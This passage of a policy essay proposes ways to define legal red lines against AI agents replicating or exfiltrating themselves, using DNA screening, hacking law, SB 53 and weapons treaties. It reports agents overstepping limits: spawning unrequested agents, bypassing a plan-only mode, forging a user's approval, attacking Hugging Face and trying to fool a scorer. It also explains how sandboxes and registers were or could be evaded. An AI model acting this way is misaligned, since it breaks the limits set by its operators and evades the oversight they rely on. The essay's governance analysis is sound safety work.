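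Biologists also face a much faster check when they order synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this check to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, companies had software for voluntarily screening orders.

On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of DNA orders a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a system that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities,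 and keep records for at least eight years.

Screening combines three of the tests that other regulators use separately: what sequence is ordered, how long it is, and who is buying it. The sequence test works like a control list, except that it can cover sequences by function. Earlier guidance from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, covered any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even one from an unregulated organism. The length test sets the minimum size for an order to be screened. The customer check separates a vaccine laboratory from someone with no good reason to want the sequence, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends verifying both the person and the institution. A dangerous sequence can therefore prompt questions without automatically blocking the sale.

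The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the laboratory, where a supplier can't see what the user is making. The machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The system has gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that a customer could get around the minimum length by splitting an order between suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover synthesisers already in use. It also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, though two bills in Congress would extend screening to them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some influence abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

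### Outcomes of concern for agents

A drafter who borrowed this method for AI agents would start with the results to prevent. Two would cover most of what people fear about replication and exfiltration:

- a running copy that its operator cannot find or cannot stop
- weights stored where their owner can neither delete them nor control who uses them

A company would need a review before deploying an agent if people with relevant expertise would expect a non-trivial likelihood of the deployment leading to either outcome.

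Defining a red line by its foreseeable result avoids some of the trouble of defining copying. When an agent's edit to a settings file makes a scaling program start more copies of the agent, nobody has to decide whether the agent or the program did the copying. The edit has no outcome of concern because the company can find and stop every copy. It would have one if it started copies on machines the company couldn't reach.

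The threshold would need to apply to the whole deployment, because a laboratory performs an experiment a limited number of times but a company may run an agent a million times. Suppose each run has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a hidden copy, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one hidden copy is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. An engineer could truthfully call the outcome highly unlikely in any one run, even though it is nearly certain over the whole deployment.

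Reviewers would also have much better evidence about what agents can do than about what they are inclined to do. Opus 4.6 usually produced a working copy when the Palisade researchers told it to, but the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. A company could cite the institute's finding, call a hidden copy technically possible but highly unlikely, and skip the review.

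A more cautious rule would have reviewers assume that the agent tries to copy itself, then work out whether its permissions would let it succeed and whether anyone could stop the copy. Engineers can answer these questions fairly well because they concern accounts, networks and keys. But the rule would send many more deployments to review, probably including every agent with a cloud account and a budget. That may be worthwhile for large deployments of the most capable models, though it would be excessive for a small firm whose agent maintains a website.

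### The five cases under review

Case A, where the agent starts extra copies in the company's own cluster, would need at most one review for the whole deployment. The number of copies doesn't matter as long as the company can shut them all down. Reviewers could also approve the nightly backup in Case B, under a plan that prevents the agent from changing the destination or starting a copy there.

The method works best in Case D, the security test in which the agent starts a copy of itself on an outsider's machine. Like an experiment, the test has a plan, a date and somebody in charge. Experts would foresee that the company might be unable to stop the copy without the machine owner's help. Reviewers could require the owner's written agreement and a reliable way to remove the copy afterwards.

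In Case C, the agent starts a new agent on the company's servers without asking. The company can switch the new agent off, so neither outcome of concern has occurred. But the event is a surprise, and under the biologists' rule for surprises, the company would stop and reassess if it suggested that a worse outcome was now likely. A company that dismissed the event as harmless could miss a useful warning.

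In Case E, review changes who is responsible for the hidden copy on the rented server. The company could no longer plead ignorance, as it could under a catch-all control, and would have to explain why nobody expected this from an agent that could order and pay for servers. This would give the company a reason to investigate before deployment and remove permissions the agent didn't need. But the approved plan would not stop the agent if it found another way to rent the server.

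### Ninety days and a few seconds

Timing is the main obstacle to copying the biologists' system. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, so a 90-day review of a deployment using Opus 4.5 would have ended about when the company wanted to switch to a model far better at replicating.

A grant proposal describes work that will take years, but engineers may change an agent's tools and permissions several times a week. Reviewing every change would stop much ordinary work, but without further review the approved plan would soon no longer match the agent in use. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the review when a change gives the agent a new way to obtain machines, money or model weights, or when the company adopts a more capable model.

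Reporting is also slow. Scientists have 24 hours to report banned research. The Palisade chain averaged 54 minutes per hop, so at that pace it could make 26 more hops in that time. A chain outside the laboratory would probably be slower or fail altogether, but a company would still need to stop the agent before writing the report.

DNA screening offers a way to divide the work between people and software. Reviewers can take weeks to decide what a deployment may do, as long as software then immediately blocks everything else. A benchtop synthesiser only has to block jobs that the screener hasn't authorised, without assessing whether the research is wise. The software that manages a company's cluster could similarly block any model outside the approved plan from starting, which would stop the unrequested agent in Case C within seconds.

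In Case E, however, a cloud provider owns the server. Like a synthesiser sold before the new policy, the server will run the job unless the provider has installed a similar check.

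## Authorisation and context as the test

In most proposals for a red line on replication, the only test is whether someone entitled to approve an agent's copying itself has done so. The Beijing statement and the Global Call both word their replication lines roughly this way. But nothing on a rented server records whether the company behind an agent agreed to have a copy there.

With this test, a drafter no longer has to describe copying in a way that distinguishes an engineer's deployment from a runaway agent's. But someone still has to decide who can give permission, how far it extends and what counts as proof of it. American courts have argued about the same questions in hacking cases for decades.

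### Gates up, gates down

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The second offence is harder to define because it concerns people who have permission to use the computer.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, used his own valid credentials to look up licence plate information in a law enforcement database for personal profit, although department policy restricted the database to police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that much of the case depended on the word "so". Under the statute, people exceed their access if they obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in that manner or circumstance", which would have turned any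 restriction on the purpose of use into a limit on access. Van Buren took it to mean "by using a computer".

In June 2021 the Supreme Court sided with Van Buren by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion describes authorisation as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. An employee who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't break this law by opening it for a bad reason, but may break it by opening Folder X, which is off limits. The dissenters compared computers to land, where a visitor admitted for one purpose trespasses by using the visit for another.

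An agent is usually in Van Buren's position. It has valid credentials for a cloud account because its work requires them, so the gate is up. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who is allowed to obtain business records for billing but obtains them to sell to a competitor. That employee doesn't violate the hacking statute, though laws on trade secrets or fraud may apply. The agent in Case E, which starts a hidden copy on a rented server, could be in the same position if it ordered the server through its company's account. A red line that used the Court's test unchanged would permit the copy whenever the agent could place orders through that account.

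In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. On one possible reading, an employee who plays solitaire at work would not break the law by ignoring a policy that limits computers to business use, but might by ignoring one that puts the whole games folder off limits. This reading is uncertain because other passages in the opinion suggest that a violation requires some kind of hacking.

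The drafter of a red line can settle the point by stating that written limits on where an agent may act are binding. "No copies outside the listed accounts" limits where copies may go, and an inspector can check them against the list. To enforce "Copies for business purposes only", an inspector would have to investigate motives. There is also less reason for leniency here than in Van Buren's case. One worry about the government's reading was that it would make criminals of ordinary people who broke a website's terms of service. Stopping an agent that has broken a written limit is much less serious than sending a person to prison.

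Hacking law can't supply the whole test, though, because it protects the computer's owner, and in Case E the agent lacks permission from its operator, the company responsible for it. A workable context test therefore needs permission from both the machine's owner and the agent's operator. These are often the same company, which is probably why so many proposals mention only one permission.

### How current texts word it

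California uses authorisation to define what AI developers must report, which is a more modest job than defining what agents may do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
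- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

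A hidden copy that has hurt nobody is not one of the first three kinds of incident. It counts as the fourth kind only if the agent deceived its developer and the deception pointed to a much greater risk. So a company could find the copy in Case E and delete it without having to file an incident report with the state. When a report is required, the developer must file it within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can use the same reporting portal.

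The fourth kind has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without it, developers would have to report every successful test for deception, and might run fewer of them. The word "this" limits the exception considerably. A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so if a model covered its tracks during one, the exception would not obviously apply. The state's whistleblower law repeats the exception, but the definition in that law refers to "foundation models", a wider class with no computing threshold, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

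SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording fits an agent inside the company fairly well, but the developer decides which transfers are authorised.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach closely but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the red line on exfiltration. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, normally within five days. This covers exfiltration by an agent as well as theft, and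 applies even if nobody has been injured.

China's approach begins with the decision instead of the harm. On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued a policy framework for agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. It calls for clear boundaries between three levels of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
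- decisions that an agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions that an agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know what an agent decides and to have the final say. The agent must not exceed its authorisation. The agencies also want developers to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses. In sensitive sectors, regulators can require filing, testing and product recalls.

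The three levels are a better starting point than a blanket requirement for human approval, because they let routine copying continue without a person approving each step. However, the passage that defines them doesn't assign any decisions to them, so copying could belong to any of the three. It also gives authority to the user, so a user who told an agent to copy itself onto a dozen servers would have authorised it, whatever the developer thought.

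### Where permission ran out

Real incidents show that the limits of a permission are often unclear, and that agents often cross clear ones. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for screenshots and shared chats in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes or concealed something. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, an agent called JARVIS had too many tasks, so it created and deployed a second agent, VISION, without asking its user.

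This is almost exactly Case C, in which an agent starts a new agent on its company's servers. JARVIS evidently had working access to deployment tools, and the published summary mentions no instruction to ask before using them. If the rule is "no copying without approval", JARVIS broke it. If the rule is "no copying beyond what the user has allowed", the answer depends on whether access to the tools implied permission to use them for copying. A second incident is clearer because the user had put a Gemini agent in a plan-only mode, in which it could propose changes but not make them. The agent reportedly started another agent with write permission and had that agent make the changes.

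Both accounts come from social media. Shaffer Shane and colleagues filtered out jokes, promotions and likely errors, but acknowledge that some reports may still be fake or exaggerated. The cases are more useful as examples of what a rule must handle than as a measure of how common such behaviour is.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much better documented. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and in its first statement OpenAI (2026) described what the test allowed. OpenAI had prompted the models to attempt advanced exploitation and deliberately removed the filters that normally block such work. The models could use the network only to install software packages and had no direct internet access. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another.

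After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

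The agents had already exceeded their permission when they contacted each other, and again when they reached the internet. Entering Hugging Face's systems was the clearest breach, because only Hugging Face could authorise that, even though OpenAI could allow almost anything on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the access to its internal datasets and credentials as unauthorised. Some agents also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which crosses the red line on exfiltration even though the data weren't model weights.

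Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet. A test based only on whether a login worked would have treated this access as authorised. But exposing a credential does not give whoever finds it permission to use it, and nobody entitled to grant the agents access had done so.

The investigators found that agents typically recognised the attack on an outside company as out of scope and joined anyway. One agent reasoned that it was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A few refused to take part.

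It is debatable whether California's law covers the incident. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which sounds like deception to subvert monitoring, but where they gave a reason, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The evaluation exception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not falsified records. The state would still have to show that the conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. PBS reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that he and 14 others have asked the company to preserve documents about the attack.

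A hypothetical case separates the two permissions more clearly. A developer tests a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tells it to stay inside, but mistakenly leaves a working login for another of the developer's own systems within reach. If the model uses the login, it doesn't enter anyone else's property, and on a purely technical reading of the Van Buren decision it does nothing wrong, because the login gave it access. But it has exceeded its permission, which covered only the sandbox.

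Developers can make breaches much rarer. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. But a lower rate alone isn't enough for a limit meant to hold without exception.

### Who can say yes, and to what

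Suppose an engineer tells an agent to keep a website online whatever it takes. The agent rents a server abroad and starts a copy of itself there, ready to take over if the original fails. The engineer's instruction is broad enough to cover this. If any instruction counts as approval, an agent could justify the hidden server in Case E by connecting the server to its task.

Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the Hugging Face attack this way. They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that those instructions contained no boundaries that OpenAI reliably enforced. They are right about enforcement, and right that calling the models "rogue" distracts from OpenAI's decision to remove safeguards. But some of the agents distinguished the test target from an outside company before attacking that company, so it is hard to say that they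 merely followed instructions.

The remedy for broad instructions is to require specific approval for copying. An instruction to achieve a goal would never count as approval. Permission would have to name the model, the machines and an end date, and anything it didn't name would remain forbidden. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, already gives similar advice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its warning that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions for users when it encounters ambiguity. Moonshot recommends explicit constraints where an agent has to stay within set limits. Specific approval is less convenient, since an engineer must decide which servers to approve before the website fails.

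Agents can also give each other permission, or appear to. During the July attack, one agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that its task didn't extend to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. A single coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, although nobody had given it any authority to delegate. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

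People deal with this by insisting that nobody can delegate a power they don't have. A junior clerk can't authorise a colleague to sign the company's cheques. Software can apply the same principle if each permission records who issued it and can be traced back to a named person through a chain in which no step adds new powers. "GO" would fail because it traces back to another agent.

The approval must also be stored where the agent can't write. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Claude wrote itself a message in the user's voice that ended "Please deploy", deployed the website, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. If a line in the chat were enough to prove approval, that message would have authorised the deployment.

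Chains of permission become harder to check when they cross between companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms with agreed rules and from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. In the first setting, a company can revoke any permission. In the other two, its agent may take requests from agents it knows nothing about, and there are no settled standards for identifying who they belong to. According to *Agents of Chaos*, NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities in an initiative it announced in February 2026. Until such standards exist, the safest rule is that a request from another organisation's agent never authorises copying.

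More basically, the company entitled to give permission may be the source of the danger. If OpenAI decides to let an agent copy itself freely across its data centres, the copying is authorised by definition. OpenAI had also authorised the reduced safeguards in the July test. Although an authorisation test protects a company from its agents, it does little to protect anyone else from dangerous actions the company approves.

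SB 53 has the same problem because large developers write the frameworks that the law makes them follow. In an early dispute reported by Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a model that reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Outsiders have little to hold a company to when it writes a rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied.

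There are permissions that no company should be able to give. A law could bar anyone from authorising a copy that its operator cannot stop, just as a building's owner can't waive the fire code. Companies would keep control of ordinary copying, and an outside body would control the exceptions. That body would have to make the hardest judgements, so it would need staff who understand the systems. This is still better than letting each developer define its own red line.

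Even a conscientious company may end up approving requests without reading them. If a busy service starts 500 copies a day and an engineer spends two minutes on each request, the reviews take 16 hours and 40 minutes a day. The company will either hire more reviewers or, more likely, end up with engineers who click "approve" by habit. One of the dangers Reid and colleagues list for systems with many agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

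The Chinese framework's three levels could reduce the number of requests. An agent could start copies within a cluster without asking, up to a number that a person had already approved. It would need authorisation to use a machine outside the cluster. Only people could change the limits or the list of permitted places. An engineer might then see a few requests a week, each involving a real decision. This works only if someone lists the permitted places and tracks what is running in them.

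### A declared boundary and a register

The fix is to record permission where an inspector can look it up. The company first declares a boundary, which is a list of the accounts, clusters and storage sites where its agents and weights may be. It then keeps a register of running copies. Each entry gives the copy's model version, machine, responsible person, approval and approval expiry date. Before loading the weights, the software that starts a copy checks the register for an entry and stops if it finds none.

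The resulting rule is that every running copy must have an entry in the register, and every entry must name a place inside the boundary. Any copy that fails either condition is a violation, whatever the agent was told and however the copy got there, so an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct a conversation or decide what an engineer meant by "whatever it takes". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope. That is a good way to study overreach, but a red line needs a yes-or-no test, which a register can provide.

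In Kaplow's terms, the boundary turns a standard into a rule, because the company decides its content before anyone acts. It also works for agents that run on published weights. The boundary belongs to the agent's operator, so a copy made with weights downloaded from a public site violates it as much as a copy made with weights taken from a data centre. However, the register would be a heavy burden for a hobbyist running one agent on a laptop.

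China's framework takes a first step towards a public register by proposing to explore registration platforms for agents. These would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers, deployment methods and certifications. As described, the platforms would help agents find and recognise each other, and identify kinds of agent more readily than individual running copies. A register for enforcing a red line has to count running copies, because a certified agent and a hidden copy of it would have the same developer and certificate.

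A company could also declare all of a cloud provider's data centres to be inside the boundary and never commit a violation. The law could prevent this by allowing a place on the list only if the company can stop any copy there without outside help, within a set time. The register also needs protection from agents. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and an agent with similar access to a register could add an entry for its copy. The register should therefore be kept on a separate system, under keys that no agent can use.

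A boundary can also cover internet access. In the July test, the models were allowed to use the network only to install software, but they used that access to reach the open internet. In August OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter restrictions on internet access. It designed the new controls so that compromising one program or service would not open a route to the internet. It is also investing in automated tests in which its own models probe the isolation. A developer could go further and forbid all live internet access while training its most capable models.

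Under the July arrangement, someone who saw network traffic had to work out whether it came from a legitimate installation. A complete ban would make any live internet connection from a training run a breach, whatever its purpose. The developer would give up whatever training could have gained from live websites, and its engineers would have to supply software packages in advance.

Developers could not simply extend such a ban to agents that customers use, because an agent that books flights or maintains a website has to be online. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on, the connection itself did not indicate a breach. For these agents, the boundary has to limit where copies may run rather than what the agent may contact.

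That is harder to enforce by cutting a cable, but the company can still stop the agent from ordering new servers. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think such hard limits, including computing quotas and credit ceilings, make runaway-agent scenarios unrealistic. The July attack is a reason to doubt this, since the agents used other people's machines and accounts. But spending limits do stop the simplest version of Case E, in which the agent just places an order.

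### The five cases with two permissions

| Case | Did the agent's operator agree? | Did the machine's owner agree? | Result with a boundary and register |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: extra copies in the company's cluster | Yes, by standing permission | Yes, same company | Allowed up to the approved number |
| B: nightly backup to a second account | Yes, in the approved script | Yes, same company | Allowed if the account is listed for storage |
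| C: unrequested new agent on company servers | Nobody asked | Only in the sense that the agent had access | Violation, as there is no entry |
| D: copy on an outsider's machine during a test | Only if the test plan includes it | Depends on the outsider | Allowed with both permissions and a temporary entry |
| E: hidden copy on a rented server | No | Yes | Violation, as the server is outside the boundary |

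This is the first test to permit A and B and forbid E without relying on a border or a forecast. It also handles the case where an agent edits a settings file and a scaling program starts four more copies as a result. If the standing permission allows eight copies, each new one gets an entry and nothing is wrong. If it allows four, the software that starts copies refuses to go beyond that number.

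For the backup in Case B, the boundary should distinguish places where weights may be stored from places where a copy may run. The second account would be listed for storage only. An agent that started a copy from the backup would violate the boundary, even though the weights were where the company wanted them.

Case C becomes a violation even if no one told the agent to ask. That result is useful, but punishing C as severely as E would be a mistake. The company can switch off the new agent in seconds, and heavy penalties would encourage companies to write standing permissions so broad that nothing on their own servers would break the rules. It would be better to treat an unregistered copy inside the boundary as a fault that the company must record and correct, and to keep the red line for copies outside it.

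In Case D, the tester would add an entry for the client's machine to the boundary for the length of the test, with the client's written agreement attached. The client would also have to accept the tester's power to stop the copy remotely. When the entry expires, any copy still running there becomes a violation, which gives the tester a strong reason to clean up. If the agent breaks into a machine that the client doesn't own, which could easily happen on a large network, that machine has no entry and the company can't add one afterwards.

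The company in Case E can no longer argue about what the agent was entitled to do. The account was valid, the provider agreed and the agent may even have been following an instruction, but the server isn't on the register. Anyone who finds the copy can establish the breach by checking the register. They can't use the register to find the server, because it lists only the copies that somebody entered.

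## Intent as the test

A register can show that a copy is in the wrong place, but not why someone made it. Under the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, purpose matters most. A tank of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but illegal at a factory where people plan to fill shells with it.

### The general purpose criterion

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise in Article I never to make, acquire or keep microbes or toxins of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.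 Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

Diplomats needed the criterion because they couldn't ban the chemicals outright. In the First World War, armies had used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which are also ingredients in commercial products. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left countries free to make and store them. According to The Trench, experts on League of Nations committees then spent several years working out the principles behind the criterion.

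A list of banned substances would also have gone out of date. Pearson explains in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals because of this criterion. The convention does have lists, but officials use them mainly to decide what countries must declare and open to inspection. When attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, they used a Novichok nerve agent, which was on none of the lists at the time. It was still a chemical weapon because the attackers' purpose was to kill someone with it.

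Inspectors can't observe purpose directly, so they infer it from evidence that is hard to explain otherwise. In the 1990s, UN inspectors became convinced that Iraq had a biological weapons programme partly because the country had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could have used. The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention lets inspectors ask whether any peaceful justification fits the facts, without having to prove what a particular official wanted.

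Even so, states have found it very hard to prove violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) defends the treaty's definition as flexible enough to cover even pathogens designed by AI, but calls the difficulty of proving intent its critical weakness. In 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of hosting American-backed biological weapons programmes. Other governments called this disinformation, and the treaty had no binding way to settle the dispute.

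Their solution is to score laboratories on four things that auditors can check: technical risk, oversight by management, negligence and transparency. A laboratory scores badly on technical risk if it keeps a dangerous pathogen without a good reason, and on transparency if it refuses audits. The scores run from 1 to 4, and their average puts the laboratory in one of four tiers. In the worst tier, the evidence suggests either deliberate misuse or dangerous carelessness, and could justify a formal investigation.

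This is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but a poor way to measure intent, because a competent weapons programme would keep excellent records. If it scored 4 for technical risk and 1 for everything else, its average would be 1.75, which is better than that of a harmless laboratory that scored 2 throughout because of untidy paperwork. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining safety with security can make accidents harder to distinguish from deliberate violations.

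The same approach would work somewhat better for agents, because they leave more detailed records than most laboratories do. An investigator could look for a false name on a server order, a deleted log or a restart program that nobody asked for. None of these is conclusive, but a company should find it hard to explain all of them as routine maintenance.

### Four degrees of fault

"Intent" covers several states of mind that criminal law distinguishes. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template that many US states have drawn on, defines four. In each of these examples, an agent ends up running a copy that its company cannot stop, and an engineer is partly to blame.

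| Degree of fault | What it requires | Copying example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wanted the result | An engineer who is about to be dismissed tells the agent to hide a copy from the company |
| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the result | An engineer moves the agent to a cheaper provider, knowing that the company will have no way to stop it there |
| Recklessness | The person was aware of a serious, unjustified risk and took it | An engineer reads that the agent has been trying to rent servers and gives it a payment card anyway |
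| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | An engineer gives the agent a payment card without checking what it did last week |

The engineer who changes provider only wants a lower bill, not an unstoppable copy, so a rule against copying *in order to* evade control would not apply. The company is still no better off than if the engineer had acted out of spite. The American export rules go somewhat beyond actual knowledge by including awareness of a high probability. The biologists' "reasonably anticipated" test is closer to negligence.

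Drafters usually require more fault when the punishment is severe. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) proposed making work on such weapons an international crime for individuals, like hijacking an aircraft. Only people who acted "knowingly" would be guilty. A reasonable belief that the convention permitted the conduct would be a defence, but following a superior's orders would not. Governments never adopted the draft, but it would be a good model for punishing people who deliberately release an AI agent to spread itself, though it would not cover an engineer who forgot to check the logs.

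### Whose intent?

When an agent copies itself, there are at least three parties whose aims can differ: the user who gave the instructions, the developer who trained the model, and the agent. The user might want a website kept online, the developer might want customers to find the model useful, and the agent might start a hidden copy that neither of them intended.

The user's intent fits most easily into existing law. If a user tells an agent to spread across other people's computers, the user is responsible, much like an adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal. The developer's purpose is less informative, because developers build most agents for general use. Few would train a model specifically to escape, so a rule based on the developer's purpose would rarely apply.

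If only human intent counts, nobody may have broken the rule in Case E, where the agent starts a hidden copy on a rented server without any person wanting it to. That copy is the one people most want to prevent, so this gap is the main reason to ask whether an agent can have intent in a sense that a court or regulator could use.

### Defining intent for machines

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) adapts several kinds of intent from criminal law. Roughly, an algorithm directly intends a result if it had other options, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and was aiming at that result. It obliquely intends a side effect that it foresees as almost certain. Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which means doing one thing in order to do another later, as when a burglar enters a building intending to steal.

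Ulterior intent covers a danger that the earlier tests handled badly. An agent might store a backup in an approved place, planning to start a copy from it next month, and today's log would show nothing wrong. But applying Ashton's definitions requires a way to determine what the algorithm is aiming at, which is easiest for a program with an explicit goal, such as a trading program that maximises profit. An agent built on a language model has instructions and habits from training, but not an explicit goal that someone could look up.

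In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define intent by what would have changed the agent's choice. An agent intends an outcome if, had the outcome its actual choice would produce been guaranteed whatever it did, another choice would have been at least as good for the agent.

Suppose an agent runs a website and gains 10 points if the site is still online at the end of the month. It can rent a server and start a copy of itself there, which loses it 1 point but raises the chance that the site stays online from 60% to 95%. Copying is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 points on average, and not copying is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent copies itself. Now suppose the site has a 95% chance of staying online whatever the agent does. Not copying is now worth 9.5 points and copying is still worth 8.5, so the agent doesn't copy itself. Keeping the site online was therefore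 a reason for copying in the first case.

Next, suppose the copy would also survive if the company switched off the original. This time we instead hold the agent's chance of survival the same whether or not it copies itself. The website agent's choice doesn't change, because it gains no points for surviving. So it didn't intend to escape shutdown, even though its action had that effect.

An agent that gains the 10 points for still running at the end of the month, with the same cost and probabilities, also copies itself. But the guarantees have the opposite effects on this survival agent. It stops copying itself if its survival is guaranteed, but not if the website is. The two agents could rent the same server with the same commands, so an inspector who read only the logs could not tell them apart.

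The definition also shows how much depends on the exact words of a red line. Both agents intend to create a copy, because neither would pay for one if an engineer had already set it up. A ban on intentional copying would apply to both, while a ban on copying with intent to evade shutdown would apply only to the survival agent. (If an agent has two reasons and either would be enough, holding one outcome fixed won't change its choice, so Ward and colleagues allow for holding several fixed together.)

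An investigator can't look up the points a language model assigns to each outcome, but can replay the episode many times with one fact changed and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, the investigator could tell the agent that the website already has a reliable spare server. This is more promising than asking the agent for its reasons, although it works only if the agent takes the new fact into account.

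### Judging conduct instead

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law should avoid asking whether an AI system has intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intent could leave no one liable for harm caused through AI. They propose objective standards of conduct instead. A court could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intent and require reasonable care. In either case, the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible.

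Intent is still useful information, as defenders of machine intent could point out, because it affects how a company should respond to a violation. The website agent needs clearer limits on where it may rent servers, whereas the survival agent may need retraining or withdrawal, because it would probably look for another way out. But a company can investigate intent after a violation without making it part of the definition. Ayres and Balkin have the better argument about what the red line itself should contain, and recent experiments on a real attack strengthen it.

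### The UK replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well models could hack. One task for Claude Mythos 5 was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

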